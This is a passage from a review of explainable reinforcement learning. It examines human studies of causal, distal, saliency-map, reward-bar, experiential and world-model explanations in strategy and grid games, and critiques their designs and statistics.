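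*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments in which participants rated different causes in an opportunity chain. They preferred deliberate actions to accidental ones, and accidental actions to natural events. When two causes were of the same type, they had little preference for the more recent one. However, these experiments concerned explanations of outcomes that had already happened, while an explanation of an agent's move usually has to refer to something that hasn't happened yet.

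Madumal and colleagues showed 30 people an agent playing StarCraft II, with causal explanations, explanations based on states and actions, or only a description of the scene. Over eight rounds, the participants then watched new behaviour and wrote their own explanations of the agent's actions, which gave 240 texts. The researchers sorted what people had written into nine categories.

Participants mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the situation most often. The agent's future actions were the third most common category. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for attacks. Participants described causes and effects even when they had seen no causal explanation, so they were not merely copying the style of the examples.

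These texts show that people readily mention later actions when they explain StarCraft II. They are weaker evidence that people want to read about later actions, or that reading about them improves people's predictions. The game may also encourage such explanations, because many of its actions do nothing useful until another action follows. Madumal and colleagues' introduction describes the explanations as "predominantly" about future actions, which is too strong because future actions were the third most common category.

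### From a causal answer to a distal one

Madumal and colleagues combined the hand-drawn graph with three components to produce explanations that include a later action. The first is a surrogate decision tree, fitted to the agent's recorded states and actions. They limited the tree to as many end points as the agent had actions, which was four in StarCraft II. It still predicted 97.4 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 86.0 per cent for a tree of unlimited size. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the small tree predicted only 72.8 per cent, so an explanation based on it would often describe the wrong policy.

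The tree shows which conditions led to an action. In one example, the agent builds a supply depot when it has no more than five allied units and more than two barracks. If a user asks why it didn't build another barracks, the software slightly changes the values on this path, starting with the condition nearest the end. When it lowers the number of barracks from three to 1.99, just under the threshold, the tree's prediction switches to building a barracks. Since barracks come in whole numbers, this means that with two or fewer, the agent would have built another. Unlike the earlier "why not" answer, this one describes the agent's own rule, or at least the tree's approximation of it.

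The second component is a causal filter. A condition in the tree may predict the agent's action but be unrelated to what the action achieves, so the software keeps a condition only if its variable also lies on the relevant causal chain in the graph. It keeps the number of barracks, for example, because barracks lead to more allied units, which lead to the rewards.

The third component predicts the enabled action. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, in this case the agent's previous states and actions. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it lies on the causal chain of the current one. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. The network learns which actions tend to follow others in the recorded games, but an action can follow another without depending on it. The causal-chain filter should remove many such cases,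 but only if the graph is correct.

The paper gives two answers to a user who asks why the agent trained a marine when it could have built a barracks. Shortened slightly, they are:

- **Causal:** Training a marine is more desirable because it gives the agent more allied units, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.
- **Distal:** The agent has fewer allied units than the optimal 18, so it trains a marine to enable an attack, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

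The distal answer adds both a later action, the attack, and a target number, 18. (The number doesn't match the example's accompanying calculation, which compares 10 allied units with 5.) If people predict better after reading distal answers, the improvement could come from the later action, the number or both. Testing the two additions separately would have required more groups.

### Ninety people and three scenarios

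The follow-up's main experiment used three scenarios. In the adversarial scenario, the agent played the simplified game described above. In the rescue scenario, it had to find a missing unit and bring it back in an aircraft, with an armed unit to deal with enemies on the way. In the collaborative scenario, a chasm divided the map into an area for the agent and an area for a human partner. The two had to build a series of structures that would let them create an "elite" unit, which the human then had to take to a base. The agent had five actions and the human had four.

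Each of the 90 participants saw all three scenarios, each under a different condition: no explanation, causal explanations or distal explanations. For example, someone might get the adversarial scenario without explanations, the rescue with causal ones and the collaboration with distal ones. In this mixed design, the researchers compared three different groups of 30 people within each scenario.

In each scenario, participants watched four clips of about 10 seconds, asked questions if they were in a group that received explanations, and rated what they had read. They then watched four new clips and answered a question about each, choosing between three actions and "I don't know". Participants earned $8.50, plus 50 cents for each correct answer beyond ten, out of a possible 12. The researchers excluded 16 people who had rushed or written meaningless reasons for their answers.

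The shares of correct answers were as follows.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescue | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Collaborative | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario. They clearly beat causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, where the gap was 31 percentage points. The gaps of 7 and 9 points in the adversarial and rescue scenarios could be due to chance. Without explanations, people in the adversarial scenario did little better than the 33 per cent expected from picking one of the three actions at random. Actions in the rescue scenario were much easier to guess, perhaps because, as Madumal and colleagues note, people can apply common sense there.

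The satisfaction ratings followed a similar pattern. Madumal and colleagues compared how often people gave the top rating of 5. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations received it about twice as often as causal ones on all four questions, for example 42 against 19 per cent for understanding. In the adversarial scenario, the only significant difference was for sufficient detail, at 56 against 40 per cent. In the rescue scenario, no difference was significant, and causal explanations were slightly ahead on three of the four questions. People there predicted a little better with distal explanations but did not like them more. Counting only top ratings discards information, because it treats a 4 the same as a 1.

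### How well the statistics hold up

Each cell in the prediction table is based on about 120 answers, four from each of 30 people. The main statistical tests treated these as 120 independent answers, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Madumal and colleagues also ran t-tests, which compare one score per person. The choice of test matters most for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario. Their advantage over no explanation has a p-value of 0.019 when the answers are treated as independent and 0.056 in the t-test, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the other two scenarios, causal explanations did not significantly beat no explanation on either test.

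The effect was about the same size in both experiments, which makes the follow-up a stronger replication than it first appears. People who watched the agent play the simplified game got about 15 percentage points more answers right with causal explanations than without them (68 against 53 per cent in the first experiment, and 53 against 38 per cent in the second). Two similar estimates are better evidence than either p-value alone. But both come from the same research group, using the same game and the same recruitment website. The rescue and collaborative results suggest that the gain may be smaller in other tasks.

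The results for distal explanations are more robust. Their advantage over no explanation remains in all three t-tests, with p-values below 0.001 in the adversarial and collaborative scenarios and 0.010 in the rescue scenario. The p-values are not corrected for the study's nine comparisons, and the rescue result would no longer be significant after a standard correction. The difference between distal and causal explanations in the collaborative scenario would still be clearly significant.

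The published figures have some smaller problems. One row of the comparison table gives 0.50 for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, while another gives 0.53. The test statistic and the count of 64 correct answers out of 120 both imply 0.53. An earlier version of the paper lists only 112 answers for the no-explanation condition in the collaborative scenario, although the reported proportion correct, 0.46, is based on 120. If eight answers were missing, the true proportion would be 0.50, and distal explanations would still be far ahead.

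The p-values reported for the t-tests match a paired test, which is meant for two scores from the same person, but the scores compared in each scenario came from different people. An unpaired test would have been more appropriate. It would probably not change the conclusions about the large differences, and it gives no reason to treat the borderline p-value of 0.056 as more certain.

A bigger concern is that the collaborative scenario didn't test prediction. In the other scenarios, participants answered "What will the agent do next?" In this one they answered "What would you do next?", and the correct answer was the action that best supported the agent. A participant could choose that action without being able to predict the agent's next move, or predict the move correctly and still choose an unhelpful response. The score of 0.81 therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.60 and 0.80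 in the other scenarios.

The participants also answered after watching recorded clips, so they could stop and think. Those who had read distal explanations were better at picking a helpful action in this setting, but the study didn't test whether they would be better teammates in live play.

Distal explanations helped most here, perhaps because a partner who knows what the agent is preparing to do can choose an action that makes it possible. A causal answer that gives only the next effect and the final goal leaves the partner to work out the steps in between, and this task involved a series of buildings. But the scenarios also differed in their maps, actions and goals, so the advantage may have little to do with collaboration itself. Madumal and colleagues say they don't yet know why distal explanations did so much better in this scenario.

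### Learning the graph from data

All of these explanations depend on a graph that someone has drawn correctly. Saulières calls this the main shortcoming of the distal method, and Madumal and colleagues accept that drawing graphs by hand may be infeasible in larger environments. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a summary of his doctoral work, Madumal (2020) adds that answers from a large graph could overwhelm the user. He planned to have software learn the graph, and to adjust the amount of detail to what the user already knew.

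*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes an early attempt to learn the graph, tested on a StarCraft II task in which the agent builds marines. The software found that supply depots allow the agent to build barracks and support more marines, which is a sensible reason to build them. It found no link between the number of workers and the agent's later supply of money, although workers gather resources in the game. The researchers concluded that the agent had not tried building more workers often enough for the link to appear in the data. A person drawing the graph by hand would have included the link, which would have hidden this gap in the agent's experience.

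*CausalXRL*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends this approach to MicroRTS, a simpler strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid. Experts still choose the variables, which are mostly counts of units and buildings, such as the number of enemy barracks, but software learns the arrows between them. The arrows are no longer labelled with actions, because many units move at once and one change can result from many actions by both sides.

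For each pair of variables, the software fits a statistical model that predicts how one will change, given the values of the other and the remaining variables. It then estimates, for each recorded situation, how much the prediction would differ if the supposed cause were higher. It draws an arrow only if the middle 95 per cent of the estimates lie on the same side of zero. These arrows form a global graph of the agent's games. The same models also produce a local graph for a single moment, with a number on each arrow for the strength of the effect. In one local graph, arrows lead from the agent's barracks to its ranged units, which attack from a distance, and then to a fall in the number of enemy "heavy" units. Soon afterwards in that game, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroys a heavy unit.

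Learning the arrows introduces errors of its own. The method assumes that the chosen variables include everything relevant, because a missing common cause can produce a false arrow. Its strict threshold can also remove true arrows. Barracks are the only buildings in MicroRTS that can produce heavy units, but in a test of different thresholds, the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavy units appears at 90 per cent and disappears at 95, the method's normal setting. A user who sees no arrow might wrongly conclude that the two are unconnected.

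The participants in the human study were eight experts, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. By contrast, Madumal's participants rated their StarCraft II experience at an average of 2.02 out of 5 in the first study and 1.47 in the second. The experts used the system over a video call and described their reasoning aloud. With the local graphs, they answered eight out of eight prediction questions correctly. Without the graphs, they answered four out of eight, although they could look back at earlier positions and see scores for how much each feature mattered.

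Everyone took part in both conditions, with different questions in each, so the totals imply that each person answered one question per condition. Four experts were right only with the graph, and none was right only without it. If the graph made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). The researchers describe the evidence as exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons.

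The questions may also have favoured the graphs. One question was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Someone with the local graph could answer by following the arrow from enemy heavy units, so the question tested only whether they could read the diagram.

The experts rated the local graphs highly, with averages of 4.63 out of 5 for understanding and 4.50 for satisfaction. They gave the global graph 3.75 for sufficient detail, partly because it did not show the strength of each effect. The questionnaire covered only the new graphs, so there are no ratings of other explanations to compare these with. Participants may also be reluctant to criticise researchers' work when talking to them.

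A study of this size is better suited to showing how people misread an explanation. One expert saw arrows in both directions between the agent's heavy and ranged units, each marking a negative effect, and thought they contradicted each other. After the experimenter stepped in, the expert understood that the agent was trading one type of unit for the other. Someone with years of experience in such games needed help, so a beginner working alone would probably struggle too. The arrows may also be unreliable, because both disappear from the global graph when the researchers raise the threshold from 95 to 99 per cent.

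## Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Software computes saliency maps and reward bars from the agent's own networks, so they avoid a problem with hand-drawn causal graphs, which can be right about a game but wrong about the agent playing it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 124 people without AI training. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (same lead authors, 2020) gave a fuller account of the same experiment.

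### A tank with four choices

StarCraft II offers so many actions that viewers can miss the one a researcher asks about, so Anderson and colleagues built a much smaller game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. Forts, towns, cities and other tanks surround it, some friendly and some hostile. At each decision point, the agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points when enemies are damaged or destroyed, and loses points when it or its friends are. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. The round ends when it dies.

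A big fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank, which may be destroyed before it can earn more points. On the first map, the agent earned 21 points for damaging its target and 100 for destroying it.

### How the software makes the bars

The agent learned six types of reward: damage to enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and the destruction of each. Each type has its own neural network to estimate its share of the Q-value, written Q_c(s, a). After each move in training, the software updates every estimate:

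Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α[R_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)]

R_c is the reward of that type just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves and was 0.1 throughout. The discount factor γ was 0.9. All six networks use the same next action, so their estimates describe the same future and can be added together.

With six types and four actions, the display has 24 bars. The papers don't give the bars' values, so the figures below are invented. Suppose the agent can attack a big enemy fort or an enemy tank threatening a friendly city.

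| Source of expected reward | Attack fort | Attack tank |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +60 | +40 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | +150 | +90 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −20 | −20 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −30 | −30 |
| Towns or cities damaged | −25 | −5 |
| Towns or cities destroyed | −40 | −10 |
| Total | 95 | 65 |

The agent attacks the fort. Compared with attacking the tank, this gains 80 more points from enemy forts and loses 50 more in towns and cities, a net gain of 30. Attacking the tank still has positive values for enemy forts because the agent expects to attack forts on later maps.

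The 50 points for harm to friendly forts illustrate a real fault in the agent. After training, it appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option, yet its estimates often included large penalties for doing so. During training it had sometimes moved at random to explore, and had hit friendly units by accident. The penalties stayed in its estimates, and so in the bars, after the exploration stopped.

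### How the software makes the saliency maps

To make a saliency map, the software changes one attribute of one object and measures how far an estimate moves:

saliency = |Q_c(changed situation, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

The saliency method turns an enemy into a friend, a big object into a small one, or a city into a fort. It can also remove a tank or change an object's health by 30 per cent. Each attribute has its own map, so each bar has five maps. Brighter colours mark objects whose attributes matter more to the estimate.

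The absolute value discards the direction of the change. If changing one object moves an estimate from −40 to −10 and changing another moves it from −40 to −70, both objects look equally bright.

### Descriptions of the agent

Anderson and colleagues recruited students at Oregon State University, excluding anyone who studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Of the 124 participants, 97 had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games. The control group saw only the game. The saliency group also saw saliency maps, the bars group also saw reward bars, and the combined group saw both. The published statistics imply that each group had 30 to 32 people.

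At each of 14 decision points, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and gave their reasons. They saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it only afterward, so the predictions tested what they had learned from explanations of earlier decisions.

At the end, participants described the agent's method. Anderson and colleagues gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer insights and deducted up to 15 points for errors, such as thinking that the agent tried to keep its tank alive.

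Only the combined group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The papers plot the scores but don't give averages. Anderson and colleagues' published analysis implies a difference of about 23 points between the two groups (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 38).

The experiment doesn't show that people need both explanations. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, those with bars scored higher (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the group that saw bars and maps together, so neither isolates the effect of one explanation. The simplest reading is that bars help, maps may help a little, and the experiment was large enough to detect only their joint effect against the control group.

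Part of the gain may come from the marking scheme. Participants earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the bars show the total it maximises. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen bars. The answers about the agent's misplaced fear of harming friends are better evidence that the bars taught people something, because this fear was hard to detect from the agent's moves. All eight people who noticed it had seen bars, although more than 50 others had seen them and didn't mention it. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent became reckless near death had seen saliency maps, but that split could easily be due to chance.

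The groups also differed in background. Engineering students made up 39 per cent of the control group and 66 per cent of the combined group. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because engineers in the combined group scored slightly lower than its other members.

### Predictions at each decision

Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session in any group. Anderson and colleagues do not compare the groups overall because they think opposite effects in different situations would cancel out.

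| Decisions | What the agent did | Who predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Made an easy choice, such as attacking the only enemy | At least 75% of the control group |
| 4, 7 | Ignored an enemy tank and attacked another enemy | No group above 25%, but people with bars did better |
| 10, 12 | Attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group above 25%, but the combined group did best |
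| 6, 9, 11 | Attacked the weakest enemy at decision 6 | Control group did best, combined group worst |

None of the six reward types covers enemy tanks, which probably explains why the agent ignored them when it had another enemy to attack. Many participants expected it to defend its friends. At decision 4, the journal paper counts 19 correct predictions, 68 per cent of them from people who had seen bars. That is about 13 of 62 people with bars and 6 of 62 without, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper also says that 77 per cent got this decision wrong, which doesn't fit with 19 correct answers out of 124.)

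Anderson and colleagues attribute the results at decisions 6, 9 and 11 to overload. One person in the combined group said finding the main factor in the maps and bars was "confusing all around". This group ran out of time on 17 occasions, while the other three groups together did so on 10. At every decision, seeing both maps and bars added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who had seen bars, with or without maps, reported higher mental demand than people who had seen only maps (p = 0.007).

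The evidence of overload is fairly strong, but the evidence that overload made predictions worse is not. With about 31 people in each group, the difference between two groups at one decision has a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points. If the groups' ranking at each decision were random, there would be about a one in ten chance of the control group coming first and the combined group last at three or more of the 14 decisions. The combined group also saw four rows of saliency maps while the saliency group saw one, so the number of maps, rather than their combination with bars, may have been the problem.

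### Why descriptions and predictions can disagree

Two answers at decision 6 show that someone can predict the agent's action correctly without being able to describe its general behaviour, or the reverse. A person in the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The marking scheme deducted points for stating this as a general rule, because the agent usually preferred healthy targets. A person in the combined group wrote that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which would have earned credit in a description, but predicted the wrong target.

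A prediction also requires people to weigh general rules against each other. In the invented example, the agent attacks the fort because it gains 80 points and loses 50. If the loss were 90, it would attack the tank. Someone could correctly write that the agent maximises its score without knowing which target it would attack on a new map.

The bars may have drawn attention away from the map. People in the bars group referred to the current game situation in an average of 9.1 of their 14 reasons, compared with 11.6 in the control group. On average, they tried to imagine the next set of bars 3.5 times, while people in the saliency group tried to imagine their next explanation once. Everyone in the bars group got decision 10 wrong. One of them expected an attack on the big fort with the lowest health, without considering the tank's health, which Anderson and colleagues think mattered there.

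Scoring each prediction as right or wrong can also hide partial understanding. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving partial credit according to how highly the agent values the option a person chose. Someone who picks the agent's close second choice would score more than someone who picks a friendly city. The researchers apply the method to the data from the tank game and to a new study in which 86 people predicted an agent's move among 36 squares on a board.

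### What a saliency map leaves out

If the city in the invented example is bright on a saliency map, its attributes affect the agent's estimates, but the map doesn't show whether the agent will defend the city or give it up. Reward bars show that trade-off, but not which features of the scene produced the numbers.

This matters less when people only need to identify what the agent relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), participants watched two agents play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. The researchers had added dots to the screen that gave one agent hints. Without saliency maps, 67.7 per cent of participants thought this agent was mainly using the ball. With maps, the same percentage said it was using the dots. Everyone saw the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may have helped, but the maps revealed a fault that is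 hard to see from the play alone.

Predicting an action is harder. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) removed whole objects from Ms. Pacman scenes to show which ones raise the agent's expected reward and which lower it. Their 40 participants judged whether sets of maps matched video clips and were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Half of the participants then predicted moves from maps and half from ordinary screenshots. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed that test and Anderson's and found no clear advantage for saliency maps in either.

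More focused saliency maps may help somewhat. *Explain Your Move* (2019) reports that people found its maps of chess positions easier to interpret than existing ones. But a viewer's interpretation of a map still needs to be tested against the agent's behaviour, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) proposes testing it by intervening in the game.

### Saliency maps added to policy summaries

Huber and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether saliency maps work better when people watch well-chosen moments. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents: one on the normal score, one to eat power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Each video summary had five short clips, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that leaves out near-duplicates. In this study, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV ranked moments by the gap in value between the best and second-best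 actions, not the best and worst, because the worst action's value was unreliable in a game with nine overlapping actions. Half of the summaries had saliency maps overlaid in green.

The 133 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, each saw one type of summary. They chose up to three objects they thought were most important to each agent and described its strategy. They then chose which agent in each pair they would want to play on their behalf, and earned a bonus if it was the better player.

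| Summary | Object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected moments with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown selected moments scored higher than those shown random moments on both the object task (p = 0.008) and the comparisons (p = 0.014). People who saw random moments did little better on the comparisons than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Selected moments also raised satisfaction with the summaries in the object task, from 3.17 to 3.63 out of 5.

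Saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these measures. The results closest to significance were for the comparisons based on random moments (p = 0.062) and the written descriptions based on selected moments, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). However, the published p-values match one-sided tests for improvement, and two-sided tests would roughly double these two values. One-sided tests for improvement also can't detect harm, and with random moments the object score fell by half when people saw saliency maps.

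The written descriptions suggest that the two explanations convey different things. People with saliency maps more often noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pacman, while people who saw selected moments more often identified the agents' goals. Many people with maps ignored them. As a group, people with maps mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave.

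In pilot studies, others misread widely spread highlighting as a sign of a good agent, because they thought it was considering more information. In fact, that agent had not yet learned what was important. The 19 participants who had studied or researched AI seemed to benefit more from the maps when comparing agents, but each group had only four or five of them, so this is weak evidence.

Because of these results, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined summaries with reward bars instead, to help people judge an agent's preferences. Saliency maps did no better in the 2025 Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, where people using them identified agents' goals with close to chance accuracy.

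## Explanations that answer "why not the move I expected?"

People often ask for an explanation because they expected the agent to do something else. In the StarCraft II studies, software answered such questions from a hand-drawn causal graph. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no graph. It compares the agent's route with the one the person expected and describes the rewards and dangers near each. The paper reports a test with 81 people, and the 2025 journal version, which has the same title, adds a second experiment with 96.

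### How influence predictors work

Like reward decomposition, the method treats each source of reward separately. Alabdulkarim and colleagues train an extra network for each source alongside the agent. These networks, called influence predictors, learn from the agent's experience but don't affect its choices. In the tank game, by contrast, the networks that produced the reward bars also chose the agent's targets.

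Each predictor learns the rule

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward just received from source c and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation, s′. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so U_c measures how strong an influence is, whether good or bad.

In the first experiment, the agent lost one point for stepping on a dangerous object, and γ was 0.5 for the predictors. The danger predictor should give 1 if the agent could step on the object with its next action, 0.5 if the object is two actions away, and 0.25 if it is three away. Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent heads straight for the object, so the number measures how close the danger is, not how likely the agent is to step on it.

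To get an explanation, a person names the action they expected. The software simulates the agent's own route to the end of the episode, then a second route that starts with the person's action, and averages each predictor along both. Suppose the agent's upper route passes three squares that are three, four and three actions from a dangerous blue object, and the person's lower route passes squares that are two, one and two actions away. The danger predictor then averages about 0.21 on the upper route and 0.67 on the lower one. The software uses a sentence template to turn this difference into an explanation that the lower route passes regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

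The predictors only approximate the agent's reasons. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how often the agent chose the action with the highest net influence (positive minus negative). It did so in 72 per cent of cases in the first experiment's environment and 73 per cent in the second's. In the first, agreement rose to 83 per cent where at least one influence was fairly strong, which is probably where people most need an explanation. When the agent chooses a different action from the one the predictors rank highest, the software may still give a sensible-sounding reason for it.

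### Eighty-one people in a grid world

In the first experiment, an agent had to reach a green square by going up or down past coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. Participants predicted its route on three maps without being told which shapes to avoid. On the first map, the researchers chose the dangerous shape after each person had answered, so that everyone's prediction was wrong. That shape stayed dangerous on the other two maps.

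After each prediction, participants saw the agent's actual route. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw the average Q-value of each route, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. A third saw a heatmap of the agent's values across the map, and a fourth read experiential explanations.

| Group | Second map correct | Third map correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
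| Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| No explanation | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Someone guessing would get both maps right 25 per cent of the time. People with no explanation did much better, which means many of them had worked out the dangerous shape from the agent's routes alone.

Significantly more people got both maps right with experiential explanations than with no explanation (p < 0.05), though the difference was only narrowly significant. The published test statistic gives that p-value only with one degree of freedom, but the paper reports three. The percentages imply that 18 of 21 people got both maps right with experiential explanations, compared with 11 of 20 without any. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.04 for that difference.

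Experiential explanations did better than Q-values and heatmaps, but the lead was not significant. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report a lead of just over 9.5 percentage points, which matches the gap to Q-values on the second map. The share of participants who got both maps right was 19 points higher than with Q-values, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 44. The experiment was too small to show whether experiential explanations are better than the alternatives.

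Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because predicting the route mainly required knowing which shape the agent avoided. Unlike the Q-values and heatmap, the experiential explanation named that shape. A group that read "the agent avoids blue squares" might have done just as well, without influence predictors. But participants still had to apply the fact to a new map, so the explanation didn't directly give them the answer.

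Participants rated the explanations on five-point scales. Experiential explanations scored 4.38 for understandability, significantly higher than Q-values (3.28) and heatmaps (3.00). They also scored significantly higher than heatmaps for satisfaction (3.71 against 2.63) and completeness (3.62 against 2.42). In written comments, 81 per cent of the experiential group called the explanations useful, compared with 48 per cent for Q-values and 32 per cent for heatmaps.

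Experiential explanations had the highest average on every quality except trust. People were asked whether the explanations let them judge when to trust the agent and when not to. A sentence about one danger on one map gives little basis for that judgement, even if it makes the agent's route easy to follow.

### Ninety-six people and a disguised game

For the second experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The agent, called Jade, had to gather materials and make tools to dig up a diamond. It had 15 influence predictors for goals such as collecting wood and for penalties such as killing a zombie. The researchers disguised the objects so participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of Minecraft. Trees looked like rocks, zombies looked like ducks and the diamond looked like an electric torch.

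Participants first guessed which of two options the agent would choose. One group then read an experiential explanation of the choice, one saw the agent's value for each option, and one saw only the correct answer. Participants then took the prediction test at a later point in the game. Some predicted what the agent would do, and others predicted what it would avoid.

| Group | First guess | Prediction test |
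|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 41% | 72% |
| Agent's values | 28% | 28% |
| No explanation | 38% | 34% |

The experiential group's advantage in the prediction test was large and statistically significant, but the test may mostly have measured whether people remembered what they had read. According to one example explanation, after getting wood from the sparse forest, Jade will prioritise building a table, making a stone pickaxe and getting stones. Someone who remembers this list already has a good idea of what Jade will do later. The experiential group also did significantly better at ranking the influences on Jade's first decision, but the explanation had just listed the main ones.

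Alabdulkarim and colleagues argue that the explanations did not simply give the answers away, because not everyone relied on them. In the experiential group, people based 43 per cent of their reasons on the explanation alone. This shows that some participants used other information as well, but the text could still have contained the answer.

The disguises probably enlarged the gain too. Before any explanation, only 35 per cent of all participants chose correctly between two options. That is worse than guessing, so the pictures seem to have misled people. A player who could see the zombies would need less help to predict that Jade would avoid them.

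Experiential explanations again had the highest average ratings for everything except trust, but this time only the difference for sufficient detail was significant. The paper says this difference favoured experiential explanations, but the printed averages show the opposite (3.33 for experiential explanations and 4.06 for the agent's values), and readers can't tell which is right. One participant who answered every question correctly still complained of not knowing Jade's goal, so people could predict the agent well without getting a satisfying account of it.

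### Showing what the agent expected to see

Some of the same researchers then tried to help people work out why an agent had failed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates a picture of how the scene would have needed to look for the agent to take the action the user wanted.

The method uses a world model, a network that predicts the next scene from the current scene and an action. Given the action the user wanted, this model predicts the scene that would have followed. A second network, the reverse world model, then predicts the scene that should have come before that one. It learns this from the agent's recorded experience played in reverse. For example, if a robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour, this earlier scene might show a pallet of the right colour.

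The reverse model learns which scenes tended to come before others in training, so the scene it generates may not be one in which the agent would choose the desired action. Running the policy on that scene would test this, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing so.

The researchers recruited 70 people to diagnose agents that made coffee in a modified version of Crafter, using unlikely ingredients such as lava. They had trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that small changes would make it fail. They then removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants watched a video of the resulting failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Everyone then described the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases, so a random answer had a one in 16 chance of being right.

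| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object the task needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object the task needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the task needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference is significant in every row. The combined test for all four scenarios treats each person's four answers as independent, but the separate tests, which use one answer per person, also show a significant difference.

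In this task, participants have already seen the agent's behaviour and must identify what in the environment caused it. This differs from next-action prediction and is closer to the test in which participants look for a change that would alter the agent's action. A person who can find the cause may be able to correct the agent by putting the missing object back, but Singh and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test whether participants could predict what the agent would do in another kitchen.

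The explanation nearly gave participants the answer, because they could compare each snapshot with the picture beside it and look for the object that had moved or disappeared. They still had to decide which difference mattered, and over a third of their answers were wrong. The hardest case was the removal of an object the recipe didn't need, perhaps because people assumed the agent didn't need it either.

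Someone repairing a robot needs an explanation that reveals the cause, but the study doesn't show that revealing it requires a reverse world model. Each agent had trained in one fixed layout, so an ordinary picture of that layout might have worked just as well. Giving one group such a picture would have tested this.

Participants who saw the generated pictures were more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004) and reported a lower workload (p ≈ 0.0001). They took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario. They also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034), which Singh and colleagues count as a success. But the researchers had built the agents to be brittle, and all participants had just watched them fail or perform badly four times. If participants were rating the agents and not the error reports, their higher trust was misplaced.

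### Explanations written by language models

Sentence templates are rigid, so some researchers now use language models to write explanations of single decisions or whole policies. But a language model can give a plausible reason that isn't based on how the agent decides.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by giving the model a description of the agent's decision rule. They fit a decision tree to the agent's recorded behaviour, find the path that leads to the action in question, and put that path into the prompt. For comparison, they also prompted language models with examples of the agent's past situations and actions instead of the path.

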